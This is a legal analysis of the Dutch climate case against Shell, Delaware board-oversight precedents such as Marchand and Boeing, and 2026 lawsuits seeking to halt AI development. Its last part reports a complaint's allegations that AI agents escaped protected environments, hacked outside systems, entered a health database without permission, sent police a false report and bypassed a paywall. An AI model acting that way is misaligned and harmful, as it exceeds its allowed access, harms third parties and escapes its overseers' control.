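The judges reasoned that protection from dangerous climate change is a human right. Human rights mainly bind governments, but Dutch judges also use them to interpret open standards in disputes between private parties. The judges also used the United Nations and OECD guidelines on responsible business, which are not binding but which Shell had endorsed. Both guidelines make companies responsible for the harm they contribute to. How much a company must do depends on how serious the threat is, how much the company has contributed to it and how much it can do about it. The court expected more of Shell than of most companies because Shell has been a major seller of fossil fuels for over a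 century.

Shell argued that only legislators can balance the climate against the need for affordable and secure energy. The court accepted that regulation affects what the duty requires, but not that regulation replaces the duty. The European Union has made companies buy emission allowances, report their emissions and draw up transition plans, but no legislator has said that doing all this is enough. A company in a lawful, regulated industry can therefore follow every specific rule and still breach the general duty.

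The claim over emissions from Shell's own operations and the energy it buys failed because there was no breach to prevent. Shell already planned to halve these emissions by 2030 from their 2016 level, slightly more than Milieudefensie was asking for, and had cut them by 31% by the end of 2023. The main dispute was about Scope 3 emissions, which are much larger and come mostly from customers.

### From a global average to one company

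The appeal judges accepted a broad scientific consensus that the world must cut emissions by a net 45% by 2030 to have a reasonable chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C. They would not apply that figure to Shell because it is an average across every country and industry, and Shell's products and customers differ from the world's as a whole. If Shell sells gas to a factory that used to burn coal, its Scope 3 emissions go up, but the world's emissions may go down because coal is dirtier. Many of Shell's customers also use its fuel for transport or heating, where alternatives are taking longer to arrive.

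The Hague Court of Appeal then looked for a figure for oil and gas alone. The experts called by both sides disagreed. Even after Milieudefensie converted their estimates to a common starting year, the cuts ranged from 28.5% to 51.7% for oil and from 30.1% to 50.5% for gas. Some studies measured production and others measured emissions. The estimates also changed over time. In 2021 the International Energy Agency (IEA) projected cuts of about 35% for oil and 18% for gas by 2030, but two years later its figures were 28% and 23%. The court did not adopt the IEA's numbers because it thought this would turn a changeable projection into a binding rule for one company, which the IEA had never intended.

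The precautionary principle did not help Milieudefensie either. Under this principle, decision-makers should not use scientific uncertainty about a danger as a reason to do nothing. The judges were sure of the danger but unsure which limit to impose, and they did not think the principle allowed them to resolve that uncertainty against a private company.

Milieudefensie (2026) reports the main criticism of this reasoning, which its lawyer Roger Cox put to the Supreme Court. The appeal judges considered human rights, guidelines and Shell's history when they decided that Shell has a duty, but looked only for a scientific consensus when they decided what the duty requires. Cox called these questions "two sides of the same normative coin" and said the same broad approach should apply to both.

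This is a good objection, because scientists do not publish consensus figures for individual companies, so the court set a test that almost no claimant could pass. Judges regularly choose a number without a consensus, for example when they set damages for an injury. They have also done so in a climate case, *Urgenda* (2019), in which the Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order that the state cut emissions by 25% by 2020, the bottom of the range scientists had given for industrialised countries.

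A similar minimum for Shell would be harder to find. The lowest cut Milieudefensie had asked for was 25%, and its converted estimates were all higher, but Shell disputed the conversion. The IEA's latest figure for gas was only 23%, and Shell said EU policy implied 12% for oil and 18% for gas.

Sharing out a global cut in emissions is only partly a scientific problem. It also depends on who can switch most cheaply, who caused most of the damage and who most needs the energy. A judge who sets Shell's share is also making assumptions about how much other companies and countries will do, and none of them are in court.

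The same difficulty can arise with any danger that many companies create together. A court can accept that the danger is real and that a company has a legal duty to help reduce it, yet find no basis for imposing a particular limit on that company. Milieudefensie at least had an agreed global figure. Someone asking a court to slow down an AI company would lack even that, because there is no accepted safe pace for the industry that a judge could try to divide among companies.

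### Would another seller take Shell's place?

The Hague Court of Appeal gave a second reason for rejecting the claim over customers' emissions, which had already failed. Dutch law requires a claimant to have a sufficient interest in the order it seeks, so the order must be able to benefit the claimant. Shell argued that this order would have no benefit because customers would buy the same fuel from another supplier.

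Shell first argued that it has no control over what its customers burn. The court rejected this, partly because Shell had set its own targets for the resulting emissions.

The second form succeeded. Only about a third of the emissions from the fuel Shell sells come from oil and gas it produces. The rest come from fuel it buys from other producers and resells. The 2021 order let Shell choose its methods, and Milieudefensie had not challenged that freedom, so Shell could have complied by reselling less. The other producers would still have pumped the oil, and another trader would have sold it. Shell's economist pointed out that when Enron, a large energy trader, went bankrupt in 2001, the oil market adjusted within a few months.

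Milieudefensie's experts answered with research on what would happen if the United States stopped issuing licences to extract fossil fuels. The research estimated that for every 100 barrels America stopped producing, the world would burn between 20 and 60 fewer, because other producers would replace the rest. The judges thought this had little bearing on Shell, because it concerned a whole country's production rather than one company's sales. They also considered it too speculative to assume that an order against Shell would make other companies more cautious about investing in fossil fuels.

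The court held only that Milieudefensie had not shown that reselling less fuel would reduce emissions. It did not find that a cut in Shell's own production would be useless, and it said that competitors find it harder to make up for lost production than for lost sales. *Background of the Shell litigation*, a commentary by the law firm Loyens & Loeff, describes the argument about whether a cut would be effective as central to the ruling. But Milieudefensie would have lost even without that argument, because the court had no specific percentage cut that it could order.

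### The appeal to the Supreme Court

The Supreme Court heard Milieudefensie's appeal on 22 May 2026. Shell again argued that lawmakers, not courts, should set limits on a company, according to Insurance Journal's *Shell in Top Dutch Court Fight Over Call to Slash Emissions* (2026). The case was still pending in mid-October, according to Donovan's *Big Oil on Trial* (2026). The court's Advocate General will give the judges an independent opinion before they rule. Chambers' *Climate Change Regulation 2026* (2026) forecast the opinion for late 2026 or early 2027 and the judgment for the second or third quarter of 2027.

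The Supreme Court will not reweigh the scientific evidence. According to Shell's statement on the hearing, the court reviews whether the appeal judges applied the law correctly and gave adequate reasons. If Milieudefensie wins, another court may therefore have to decide by what percentage Shell must cut its emissions. That would leave very little time before the 2030 deadline, so a win could help later claimants more than it helps Milieudefensie.

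Other courts remain open to climate suits against companies. A Dutch court has allowed a climate case against the bank ING to proceed, according to Milieudefensie's *De eerste overwinning in onze Klimaatzaak tegen ING!* (2026). *Courts Are Doing Their Part on Climate. But Is Anyone Else?* (Sarliève, 2026) reports a June 2026 ruling by a Paris court that the oil company TotalEnergies must account for the emissions from its customers' use of its oil and gas.

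### A ban on new fields

Milieudefensie delivered the summons in its second case against Shell on 21 April 2026. Its main demand is that Shell stop bringing new oil and gas fields into production. Milieudefensie says Shell has a stake in about 700 undeveloped fields and approved 32 new ones between May 2021 and April 2025.

The appeal ruling had encouraged this approach. Once a company has paid to develop a field, running it is cheap, so it has a strong incentive to keep pumping for decades. The judges thought it plausible that the world must limit the supply of fossil fuels as well as the demand, and said that Shell's planned investments in new fields "may be at odds" with its duty of care. They left the point undecided because Milieudefensie had asked only for percentage cuts.

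A ban on new fields could avoid having to divide up a global target. If the world must cut emissions by 45%, a judge still has to work out Shell's share. But if there is no room for new fields anywhere, Shell's share is zero, like every other company's. A ban is also easy to check, and it covers investments that Shell controls directly.

The case then depends on whether the right number of new fields is zero. Milieudefensie cites research which found that burning the oil, gas and coal from existing fields and mines would already take the world past 1.5°C. It also relies on an IEA scenario in which the world reaches net zero without new fields. But the IEA called its scenario "*a* path, not *the* path", and in that scenario demand for oil and gas falls sharply. If demand holds up, Shell can argue that the world needs new fields to replace the ones that are running out. A court that refused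 to turn the IEA's percentages into law might also refuse to turn its conclusion about new fields into law. Still, "no new fields" is a more stable answer than a percentage that the IEA revised within two years.

Milieudefensie also still wants Shell to cut emissions from oil by 70% and from gas by 78% by 2035, compared with 2022, with further cuts by 2040 and 2050. It took these figures from an IEA scenario for advanced economies, so the parties will probably argue again about averages and competing models. A judge could reject this part of the claim and still grant the ban.

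Shell argues that production would shift to other companies, according to OEDigital's *Dutch Activists Launch New Case Against Shell Over Emissions*. To close loopholes, Milieudefensie wants the court to bar Shell from transferring its new fields to anyone else and from knowingly trading in oil and gas from new fields. Shell could not meet the percentage targets by selling off parts of its business or buying carbon credits, and its production and trading divisions would have to meet them separately.

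None of this would stop a rival from developing a different field. Milieudefensie replies that if this were a defence, all the big polluters could hide behind each other and no court could ever hold one responsible. That is a persuasive reason not to excuse Shell's conduct, but it does not show that an order would reduce emissions. The American research is more useful on that point, because it suggests that rivals would replace much but not all of the lost production. A partial reduction might be enough to give Milieudefensie the legal interest it needs. The Hague Court of Appeal doubted that findings about a whole country apply to one company, so Milieudefensie will probably need evidence about Shell's own fields.

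## Marchand, Boeing and Citigroup: what Delaware asks of boards that face danger

Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company are both Delaware corporations, so Delaware law sets their directors' duties. Exculpation clauses protect directors there from damages for carelessness, so claimants usually allege a breach of the duty of oversight instead. The American cases closest to a suit to make a company slow down are therefore about ice cream, airliners, mortgages and coal mines, and hardly at all about the climate. Judges in these cases ask whether the directors honestly tried to monitor a central danger and how they responded to warnings, not whether the company should have held back.

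### From Caremark to Stone v Ritter

Delaware law once required very little oversight from directors. In 1963 the state's Supreme Court cleared the directors of Allis-Chalmers, a manufacturer whose employees had broken antitrust law. The court held that directors with no cause for suspicion did not have to install a "corporate system of espionage" to look for wrongdoing.

Allen reconsidered that rule in 1996, when he reviewed the settlement of a suit against the directors of Caremark, a health-care company whose employees had allegedly broken a federal law against paying for patient referrals. According to the Delaware Court of Chancery's Citigroup opinion, he distinguished two ways a board can cause a loss. It can make a bad decision, which the business judgment rule usually protects, or it can fail to act when proper attention might have prevented the loss. Allen thought directors could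 be liable for inattention only if it was sustained or systematic, for example if they had made no attempt to set up a reporting system. He called this possibly the hardest theory in corporate law for a claimant to win on.

The Delaware Supreme Court adopted his approach in *Stone v Ritter* in 2006. Directors breach the duty of oversight if they completely fail to set up any system for reporting and control, or if they have one but consciously fail to monitor it, which includes ignoring the red flags it produces. Either failure is enough, although the law firm Akin Gump's guide for boards, *Does AI Care About Caremark?* (2026), joins them with "and".

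Both kinds of claim require bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their job. The directors in *Stone* won on this point. Their bank had paid $50 million in fines after employees failed to comply with a law against money laundering, but the board had put considerable resources into compliance and received regular reports, so the system's failure did not show bad faith.

### Marchand v Barnhill: a board that never discussed food safety

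For years claimants almost always lost. Then, in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (Strine, 2019), the Delaware Supreme Court revived a claim against the directors of Blue Bell Creameries, one of America's largest ice-cream makers, in a unanimous opinion by Chief Justice Strine.

From 2009, inspectors found problems at Blue Bell's plants, including condensation dripping into open cartons. Tests for listeria, a bacterium that can kill, came back positive five times in 2013 and ten times in 2014, and managers knew about the results. In early 2015 the contamination spread through the company's products. Eight people in Kansas and Texas fell ill, and three of them died. Blue Bell recalled all its products, closed all its plants, laid off more than a third of its workers and had to accept new investment that diluted its existing stockholders.

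Jack Marchand, one of those stockholders, alleged that the board had no committee responsible for food safety, set aside no regular time to discuss it and did not require managers to report on it. The minutes supported his allegations. The board met on 29 January 2014, days after an outside laboratory had twice reported suspected listeria at the Oklahoma plant, and the minutes recorded no discussion of listeria. That September the directors heard that a sanitation audit "went well". They first discussed listeria in February 2015, two days after the first recall. A month later, with the outbreak spreading, they passed a resolution expressing support for the chief executive.

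The trial judge had dismissed the claim because he concluded that Marchand was complaining that Blue Bell's controls had worked badly, which is not a breach. The company had sanitation manuals, an outside laboratory and government inspections, and its managers regularly briefed the board on operations. Strine answered that these were the managers' controls and did not show that the *board* had tried to monitor anything. Managers mention operations at every board meeting, he wrote, so if that were enough, Caremark would be "a chimera". Food safety was "mission critical" to a company that sold little except ice cream, and the directors had to make a good-faith effort to stay informed about it.

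The effort required of a board can be modest. Strine left directors wide discretion over how to design a monitoring system and said he was not judging how well the system had worked. The directors might have defeated the claim, even if people had still died, by putting safety on the board's agenda every quarter and having a committee read the laboratory results.

Marchand also won on the directors' independence. He had separate claims against two executives, including the chief executive, Paul Kruse. To pursue them without first asking the board to sue, he had to raise doubt about the impartiality of directors holding eight of the board's fifteen votes. The trial judge found that he had done so for only seven. Strine added W.J. Rankin, a former finance chief who owed his career to the Kruse family. The family had also led a campaign that raised more than $450,000 to name a college building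 after Rankin. Strine was willing to infer that gratitude and friendship would make it hard for Rankin to sue Paul Kruse.

The judges ruled at the pleading stage, where they had to draw reasonable inferences in Marchand's favour. He won the right to demand evidence and go to trial, but the parties settled in 2020 for $60 million, so no court decided whether Blue Bell's directors had acted in bad faith.

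### Inspecting the board's own records

Marchand could describe the board's meetings in such detail because he had asked for the minutes before suing. A stockholder who sues on a company's behalf must plead specific facts from the start, but normally gets access to the other side's documents only after surviving a motion to dismiss. Section 220 of Delaware's General Corporation Law eases this problem by letting stockholders inspect certain company records for a proper purpose, such as investigating wrongdoing they have a credible basis to suspect.

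If a company hands over its board minutes and other board papers and none of them mention a danger, a judge may infer that the directors never discussed it. Delaware judges have encouraged claimants to gather records before suing, and Strine gave Marchand credit for doing so.

The tool is much less useful against a board that has discussed a danger at length, as Shell's directors and USS's trustee had, because the directors can then use the minutes as their defence.

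### Boeing: warnings after the first crash

A Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea in October 2018, and another 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, flight-control software reacted to a faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the nose down. Stockholders used section 220 to obtain more than 630,000 pages of records, then sued the directors for the cost to Boeing.

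In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021), Morgan Zurn allowed the oversight claims against the directors to proceed on both theories. Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, its audit committee concentrated on financial risks, and safety was not a regular agenda item. Managers mentioned safety when they chose to, often in connection with production schedules, and the board had no reliable way of receiving employees' safety complaints. Boeing, like Blue Bell, pointed to its regulator. Zurn rejected the argument, as Strine had, because obeying the Federal Aviation Administration's rules did not amount to oversight by the board.

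The Lion Air crash was the red flag. On the facts alleged, the directors treated the crash mainly as a public relations problem, accepted the managers' assurances that the aircraft was safe and did not consider grounding it until after the second crash. The lead director later told journalists that the board had responded quickly and had considered grounding the fleet, but the records contradicted him. Zurn thought these statements helped to show bad faith, because they suggested the directors knew what they should have done.

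Zurn dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers. The directors settled two months later for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid. Boeing also agreed to changes, including adding a director with aviation safety experience.

Boeing is the Delaware oversight case closest to a demand for restraint, since grounding an aircraft means halting a profitable activity because it is dangerous. But the directors faced a claim because they had never seriously considered grounding the aircraft. If they had met the day after the Lion Air crash, questioned independent engineers, and honestly concluded that the aircraft could keep flying with new instructions for pilots, the claim would have been far weaker, even if the second crash had still happened.

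### Citigroup: a danger that was only financial

Ten years before *Marchand*, Citigroup stockholders tried to use the duty of oversight to recover the billions the bank lost on subprime mortgages. They pointed to red flags that included falling house prices, a sharp rise in foreclosures, the bankruptcies of several mortgage lenders and heavy losses at rival banks. They argued that directors who saw all this and did nothing must have been ignoring their duties.

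The Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the stockholders' oversight claims against Citigroup's directors in 2009. Citigroup had an audit and risk management committee that met eleven times in 2006 and twelve times in 2007, and the stockholders could not say what was wrong with it except that the bank had lost money. The red flags they cited were mostly public information about the economy and did not point to misconduct inside Citigroup. The judge thought they showed, at most, that the directors had made bad business decisions, which the business judgment rule protects even if stockholders call them a failure of oversight. It made no difference that several directors were financial experts.

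One claim survived, according to Troutman's *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses Claims for Breach of Fiduciary Duty* (2009). It alleged that the board had wasted the company's money by approving a $68 million severance package for the departing chief executive.

### How firm is the line between business risk and legal risk?

Lawyers usually read these cases as distinguishing legal risk from commercial risk. Directors must monitor whether the company obeys the law, especially laws that protect people's safety, but they can decide how much commercial risk it takes. The distinction is sensible because a judge can compare a company's conduct with a statute, but no statute specifies how many mortgages a bank should buy. Companies also make money by taking commercial risks, whereas they are not supposed to make it by breaking the law.

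In practice, the distinction between business risk and legal compliance is less clear. The Citigroup judge accepted that a claim about business risk might succeed "under some set of facts", and said that directors act in bad faith if they consciously disregard an obligation to be reasonably informed about the business and its risks. Gentile and Christensen think such a claim is harder to win than even an ordinary Caremark claim, but directors still have a duty to pay some attention to business risk. Strine said the duty covers a company's "operational viability" and financial performance as well as its legal compliance. He also called food safety both a consumer safety issue and a compliance issue, and didn't need to separate the two because contaminated ice cream is both dangerous and illegal.

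The line also doesn't explain most of the results. The cases against the directors of General Motors and Duke Energy both fell on the legal side of it, and both boards won because they had been receiving reports. GM's conduct had led to deaths, fines and lawsuits, but its directors defeated an oversight claim because the company had a system for reporting risks to the board. The claimants' real complaint was that the system should have been better. Duke's directors won a case in 2017 about pollution from coal ash. Their board papers had identified problems with the company's disposal ponds and described what managers were doing about them.

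The distinction between illegal and merely dangerous activity seems to matter most when directors have a monitoring system, receive a warning and carry on. If the warning is that the company is breaking the law, carrying on is strong evidence of bad faith. If the warning is that a lawful activity is dangerous, the directors can say they weighed the danger and accepted it, which sounds like an ordinary business judgment. A board with no system for monitoring a lethal danger is harder to defend, whether or not a statute covers that danger, because it has made no business judgment for a court to protect.

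A 2022 case about SolarWinds, a software company, suggests that judges may be reluctant to go even that far. Russian hackers had corrupted one of its products and used it to break into customers' systems. The full board had allegedly not discussed cybersecurity for around two years before the attack. Sam Glasscock, a judge on the Court of Chancery, accepted that cybersecurity was critical to the company but dismissed the claim. The directors had not allowed SolarWinds to break any law, outside criminals had done the damage, and two board committees had at least been given responsibility for cybersecurity. He left open whether an extreme failure to monitor a business risk could ever amount to bad faith.

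### Massey Energy: profitable illegality is not a business judgment

Directors have no discretion to break the law for profit, even if they expect the profit to exceed the fines. The usual authority is Strine (2011), the Court of Chancery opinion in *In re Massey Energy Company Derivative and Class Action Litigation*. Strine reasoned that Delaware companies may pursue only lawful business, so a director who knowingly makes a company seek profit by breaking the law is disloyal to it.

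Massey was a coal company whose managers, with the board's knowledge, treated accusations of safety violations as a normal part of business. In 2005 its dominant chief executive, Don Blankenship, told mine superintendents to "run coal" and ignore requests to do anything else, such as building structures that helped ventilate the mines. He later said people had misunderstood him. In 2008 Massey pleaded guilty to crimes connected with a fire that killed two miners, and paid $20 million to settle a federal case over 4,500 alleged breaches of its water pollution permits.

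The same year, Massey settled an earlier derivative suit by creating a board committee on safety and the environment that had to report to the directors every quarter. On 5 April 2010, an explosion at its Upper Big Branch mine killed 29 miners. Massey had the kind of committee that Blue Bell's board lacked, but Strine still thought there was "little doubt" that a new oversight claim would survive a motion to dismiss. Although a reporting system protects directors who use it in good faith, it does little for a board that knowingly tolerates repeated violations.

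The committee's failure to prevent the disaster also points to a limit of oversight suits, which can make a board receive reports on a danger but cannot easily make it act on them.

In Delaware, even a promising claim against directors can disappear if the company is sold, and the Massey claimants never got a trial. Massey had agreed to sell itself to a rival, Alpha Natural Resources, and the claimants asked Strine to halt the merger because the right to sue the directors would pass to Alpha. He refused because the claims were worth little compared with the company and stockholders could reject the sale if they disliked the price. The claims' value was low partly because the claimants would have had to prove that the directors knew they were doing wrong. The stockholders approved the sale, and in 2017 the court dismissed the derivative claims because the merger had ended the claimants' standing,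 according to Potter Anderson's *In re Massey Energy Co. Derivative and Class Action Litig*.

*Massey* does not directly help a claim for restraint, which by definition concerns a lawful activity. It would help if a legislature banned the dangerous activity or set conditions on it. The decision would then no longer belong to the directors, and a board that knowingly broke the new rule could not defend itself by citing the profits.

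### Harm to the rest of a stockholder's portfolio

Customers, passengers and miners died in these cases, but the lawsuits were about the companies' losses. Strine called the losses of Blue Bell's stockholders less consequential than the deaths, though important for the litigation. If the danger had killed people without costing the company anything, Marchand would have had nothing to recover.

In suing Meta, McRitchie tried to widen the kinds of loss that count to include the damage a company does to its stockholders' other investments. Laster dismissed the case, and the ruling means that directors have no duty even to oversee those investments, according to Kramer Levin's *Court Dismisses Stockholder Suit Against Meta*.

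A board's duty to monitor therefore covers the risks central to its own company. If a company expects to profit from a technology while everyone else bears the damage, its board has less to monitor under this duty than the board of a company that expects to be sued.

### Exxon and the missing American climate case

No American derivative suit over climate change appears to have asked a judge to make a company shrink or stop a lawful business. In the best-known suits, Exxon Mobil stockholders began suing its directors and officers on the company's behalf in federal courts in 2019. They alleged that Exxon had misled investors about the carbon price it used when planning projects and about the value of some of its oil and gas reserves. The harm they described was the cost to Exxon of those statements, which it could have avoided by telling the truth and producing just as much oil.

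The allegations overlapped with those in a case that New York's attorney general brought over the same carbon price. In December 2019, a state judge ruled for Exxon after a trial, finding that the state had not proved the company misled investors. No court has ruled in the derivative suits that Exxon's directors breached their duties. The suits would be weak authority in Delaware anyway, because Exxon was a New Jersey corporation when they began.

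American law encourages claimants to sue over disclosure rather than strategy. A false statement can break federal securities law whatever the directors thought about strategy, and a judge can identify one without deciding how much oil a company should sell. A challenge to Exxon's production plans would have immediately faced the business judgment rule. The lack of an American equivalent to ClientEarth's claim is therefore some evidence that lawyers doubt such a claim would succeed, though nobody has tested this in court.

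### TransUnion and the 2025 amendments

The law has become somewhat less favourable to claimants since *Boeing*. In 2024 the Court of Chancery dismissed an oversight claim against the directors of TransUnion, a credit-reporting company that a federal regulator had accused of violating a 2017 order about how it marketed its products. The claimants said the board had knowingly let this happen, but the directors had monitored the company's efforts to comply, and managers had told them that it was complying. Directors do not act in bad faith if they try to obey an order and turn out to be wrong.

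Morrison & Foerster's *Red Flags Everywhere!* draws a more cautious lesson for directors from the TransUnion case, that a board that sets up reporting but fails to follow up on problems may still face liability. That states the law correctly, but the directors won.

In March 2025 Delaware's legislature amended the General Corporation Law in two areas. The first set of changes makes it easier for companies to protect deals in which a director or controlling stockholder has a personal interest. It also strengthens the presumption that a listed company's director is disinterested if the board has found that the director meets the stock exchange's independence tests. These changes do not alter what the duty of oversight requires. The presumption would not have helped Rankin either, because Blue Bell was not listed.

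The changes to section 220 matter more here. A stockholder who wants to inspect a company's records must now describe the purpose and the records wanted with reasonable particularity. The available records are mainly formal ones, such as the charter, board and committee minutes, and materials given to the directors. To get other records, such as emails, a stockholder usually has to show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that those specific documents are necessary. If a company has kept no minutes, a judge can order it to produce something equivalent.

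Marchand could probably still plead his case under these rules, because it rested on minutes that never mentioned listeria. The Boeing claimants would have found it harder, because their records included internal communications that showed how the directors reacted to the first crash and contradicted one director's public statements. The amendments should therefore do less harm to claims that a board had no monitoring system than to claims that it ignored a warning, because a board's minutes are unlikely to record that it ignored one.

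### Has Delaware applied the duty to AI?

*Operational AI Washing*, a Law360 article by Akerman attorneys, says that no final Delaware decision has yet applied the duty of oversight to failures in AI governance. But legal writers expect the duty to apply. Patrick Meson, a corporate lawyer at an investment bank, argues that a board needs its own structure for monitoring AI wherever the technology bears on a risk central to the business. He also points to a 2023 ruling about McDonald's, which extended the duty to officers within their areas of responsibility. The executive in charge of safety at an AI company could therefore owe this duty, as the directors would.

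Most of this commentary is about companies that *use* AI, for example to screen job applicants or approve loans. The argument is easier to make for a company that builds AI and sells little else. Like Blue Bell, such a company could be ruined by a serious failure of its main product.

The commentators recommend procedures, all of which a board could follow without slowing its development of AI. Morrison & Foerster advise boards to decide which committee is responsible for AI, require regular reports, define which incidents managers must bring to the directors, and keep minutes showing that the board asked questions and directed action. Meson adds that directors do not have to understand how a language model works.

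The shortage of AI regulation is more likely to protect than endanger a board that monitors AI and decides to press on. The *Boeing* and *Massey* claimants could point to safety laws that the directors had to take seriously, whereas the *Citigroup* and *SolarWinds* claimants could point only to a danger. If no law forbids or limits what an AI company is doing, a stockholder who objects to its speed is in a position much closer to that of the *Citigroup* claimants. Akin Gump sees the shortage as a particular danger for directors, because without clear rules no board can be sure it has done enough. That may be true for a board that has set up no monitoring.

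## Lawsuits over AI development in 2026

American courts received several lawsuits over AI development in 2026, but none of them appears to accuse a board of breaching its duties by moving too fast. The plaintiffs who want AI companies to stop or slow down are campaign groups and state attorneys general, who rely on laws that protect the public. Elon Musk accused OpenAI of betraying its charitable mission and lost because he had waited too long to sue. Shareholders of Alphabet and Apple have sued directors, but over where the companies got their training data.

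### The California suit to stop new models

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofit groups (Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI) filed the most ambitious of these cases in San Francisco Superior Court. The defendants in their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* are Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI's for-profit company and its foundation, and two SpaceX companies that develop AI. The groups want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

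That order would restrain the companies far more than anything ClientEarth asked for in London. The groups argue that the companies are harming the public, much as Milieudefensie argued in its Dutch claim against Shell. They do not argue that any director breached a duty to Anthropic or Google, so the business judgment rule is no defence.

California's Unfair Competition Law bans three main kinds of business practice. An *unlawful* practice is one that breaks another law, and a claimant can use the Unfair Competition Law to enforce that other law. An *unfair* practice need not break any other law. California judges have never settled on a single test for unfairness, but one test weighs a practice's harm against its usefulness. A *fraudulent* practice is one that is likely to deceive the public.

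The groups rely at least on the unlawful branch. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that they call unlawful:

- having AI build more capable AI, known as recursive self-improvement;
- trying to create superintelligence or artificial general intelligence;
- putting advanced models into use when they could cause a catastrophe;
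- putting models into use that break into other people's computers;
- putting models into use that their developers may be unable to contain.

No statute bans the first two. A 2025 California law requires large AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but it does not limit what they may build. Hacking is a crime in California only when done knowingly, and the groups' main complaint is that the companies do not control what their systems do.

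The groups therefore need a broader law, and they have chosen public nuisance. In California this covers anything that injures health or interferes with the use of property, if it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. It can apply to a lawful product; in 2017 a California appeal court upheld a public nuisance ruling against paint companies that had promoted lead paint for use in homes decades earlier, knowing it was dangerous. But public authorities brought that case, and the companies had to pay to make old houses safe. An order to stop an industry from developing its next product would go much further.

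### Can campaign groups bring the claim?

Anyone could once sue on the public's behalf under the Unfair Competition Law. Since 2004, private claimants have had to show that they lost money or property because of the practice they challenge, so fear of a catastrophe is not enough.

The groups say they have had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the dangers of the companies' models. This is the right kind of allegation, because the state's Supreme Court held in *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California* (2023) that an organisation can meet the test by spending staff time responding to a practice that threatens its existing mission. Money spent preparing the lawsuit does not count.

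Public Citizen should find this fairly easy to argue, because it is a consumer group that has worked on many other subjects for decades. The Alliance for Secure AI may find it harder, because it exists to warn people about AI, so responding to AI risks is its ordinary work. Still, the rule is much more favorable to campaigners than English company law. A judge doubted ClientEarth's good faith because of its policy agenda, whereas these groups have a chance of standing because of their missions.

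### The incidents and the executives' warnings

The complaint opens with an incident in July 2026. The groups allege that hundreds of AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of just answering questions, escaped from protected environments inside OpenAI, reached the open internet and hacked an outside platform. According to Swenson, the platform belonged to another AI company. OpenAI allegedly did not find out for days.

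Several developers then began investigating other cases in which their models had acted without human intervention, and the reported number grew from dozens to thousands. The groups give four examples. AI agents tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, got into an Australian government healthcare database without permission, sent the Philadelphia police a false report, and bypassed a paywall to reach the state of Georgia's vote count data. According to the news stories they cite, the first two incidents involved OpenAI's models and the last two involved Anthropic's.

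These examples help the groups because judges are reluctant to ban something as a nuisance before it has done any harm, but the harms are far less serious than the disaster the groups fear. A false police report may justify an order to test agents more securely, or to keep them off the internet until the company can contain them, but hardly a ban on new models. To support an order that broad, the groups need to rely on the risk of a catastrophe that has not happened.

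Much of their evidence for that risk comes from the companies' own leaders. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. Elon Musk of SpaceX compared developing AI to "summoning the demon". A Google DeepMind paper warned of harms that could permanently destroy humanity. Two days before the groups sued, Anthropic told prospective investors that the entire insurance industry might not be able to cover the damage from a catastrophic AI incident.

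American judges generally admit a company's own statements as evidence against it, so the defendants will struggle to call the danger imaginary. But the quotations vary in value as evidence. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015, before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, so his statement is weak evidence of what OpenAI believes. Amodei's estimate is an opinion about the whole future of AI, not about the danger from any particular Anthropic model.

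Like Shell's directors, the AI companies can accept that the risk is real and argue that they are managing it. The groups answer that the companies have no realistic plan and do not understand their own systems well enough to make one. If the case reaches trial, the experts will probably disagree about this.

### What a judge could order

A ban on new models would be easier to enforce than ClientEarth's request that Shell manage its risks properly. The judge would have to define "new model", but could then tell whether a company had trained one. A ban on developing "artificial general intelligence" would be harder to apply. The groups define it as AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence in most or all cognitive domains, and experts could argue for years about whether a system met that definition.

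California judges can also decline a claim under this law if it would make them decide complex economic policy or do a regulator's job. The companies are likely to make this argument, and regulators are already involved. Bot Mutiny reports that the Federal Trade Commission has confirmed it is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, and that the European Union's AI Office has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that hacked outside organisations. The groups can reply that no regulator has stopped the companies and Congress has passed no comprehensive law, so the companies would be left to regulate themselves if the court declined the claim.

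The groups sued five developers together, which reduces the problem Milieudefensie faced when Shell argued that other sellers would take its place. The order would still not bind Chinese developers or American ones outside the case. An order that only moved the work elsewhere might not make anyone safer, although it would stop these companies' agents from causing harm.

Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that Meta declined to comment on the suit and the other companies did not immediately respond. No defendant had filed a response by 13 November. Australasian Lawyer's *Advocacy groups sue five AI companies* (2026), published five days later, mentions no ruling, and the court does not appear to have issued one by early December.

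### State attorneys general against OpenAI

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI in June 2026. He accused it of misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety and harming children, for example by giving information to school shooters and guidance on self-harm. Walker and Lotz (2026) reported on 28 September, in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*, that he had asked for an injunction on the grounds that OpenAI could not properly regulate its own technology. According to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*, the order would stop OpenAI and Sam Altman from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors. The motion was still pending in mid-November.

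After Florida filed the motion, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had paused training its most capable models and would not resume until it had more safeguards. That is a bigger concession than any climate claimant won from Shell, and OpenAI made it without a court order. The lawsuit may have contributed, but the July incident had already given OpenAI a strong reason to stop. OpenAI can also end the pause when it decides its safeguards are good enough, whereas the order Florida requested would give outsiders a say in that decision.

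In October, eight more states sued OpenAI in courts across the country, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others. The states want financial penalties and an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values.

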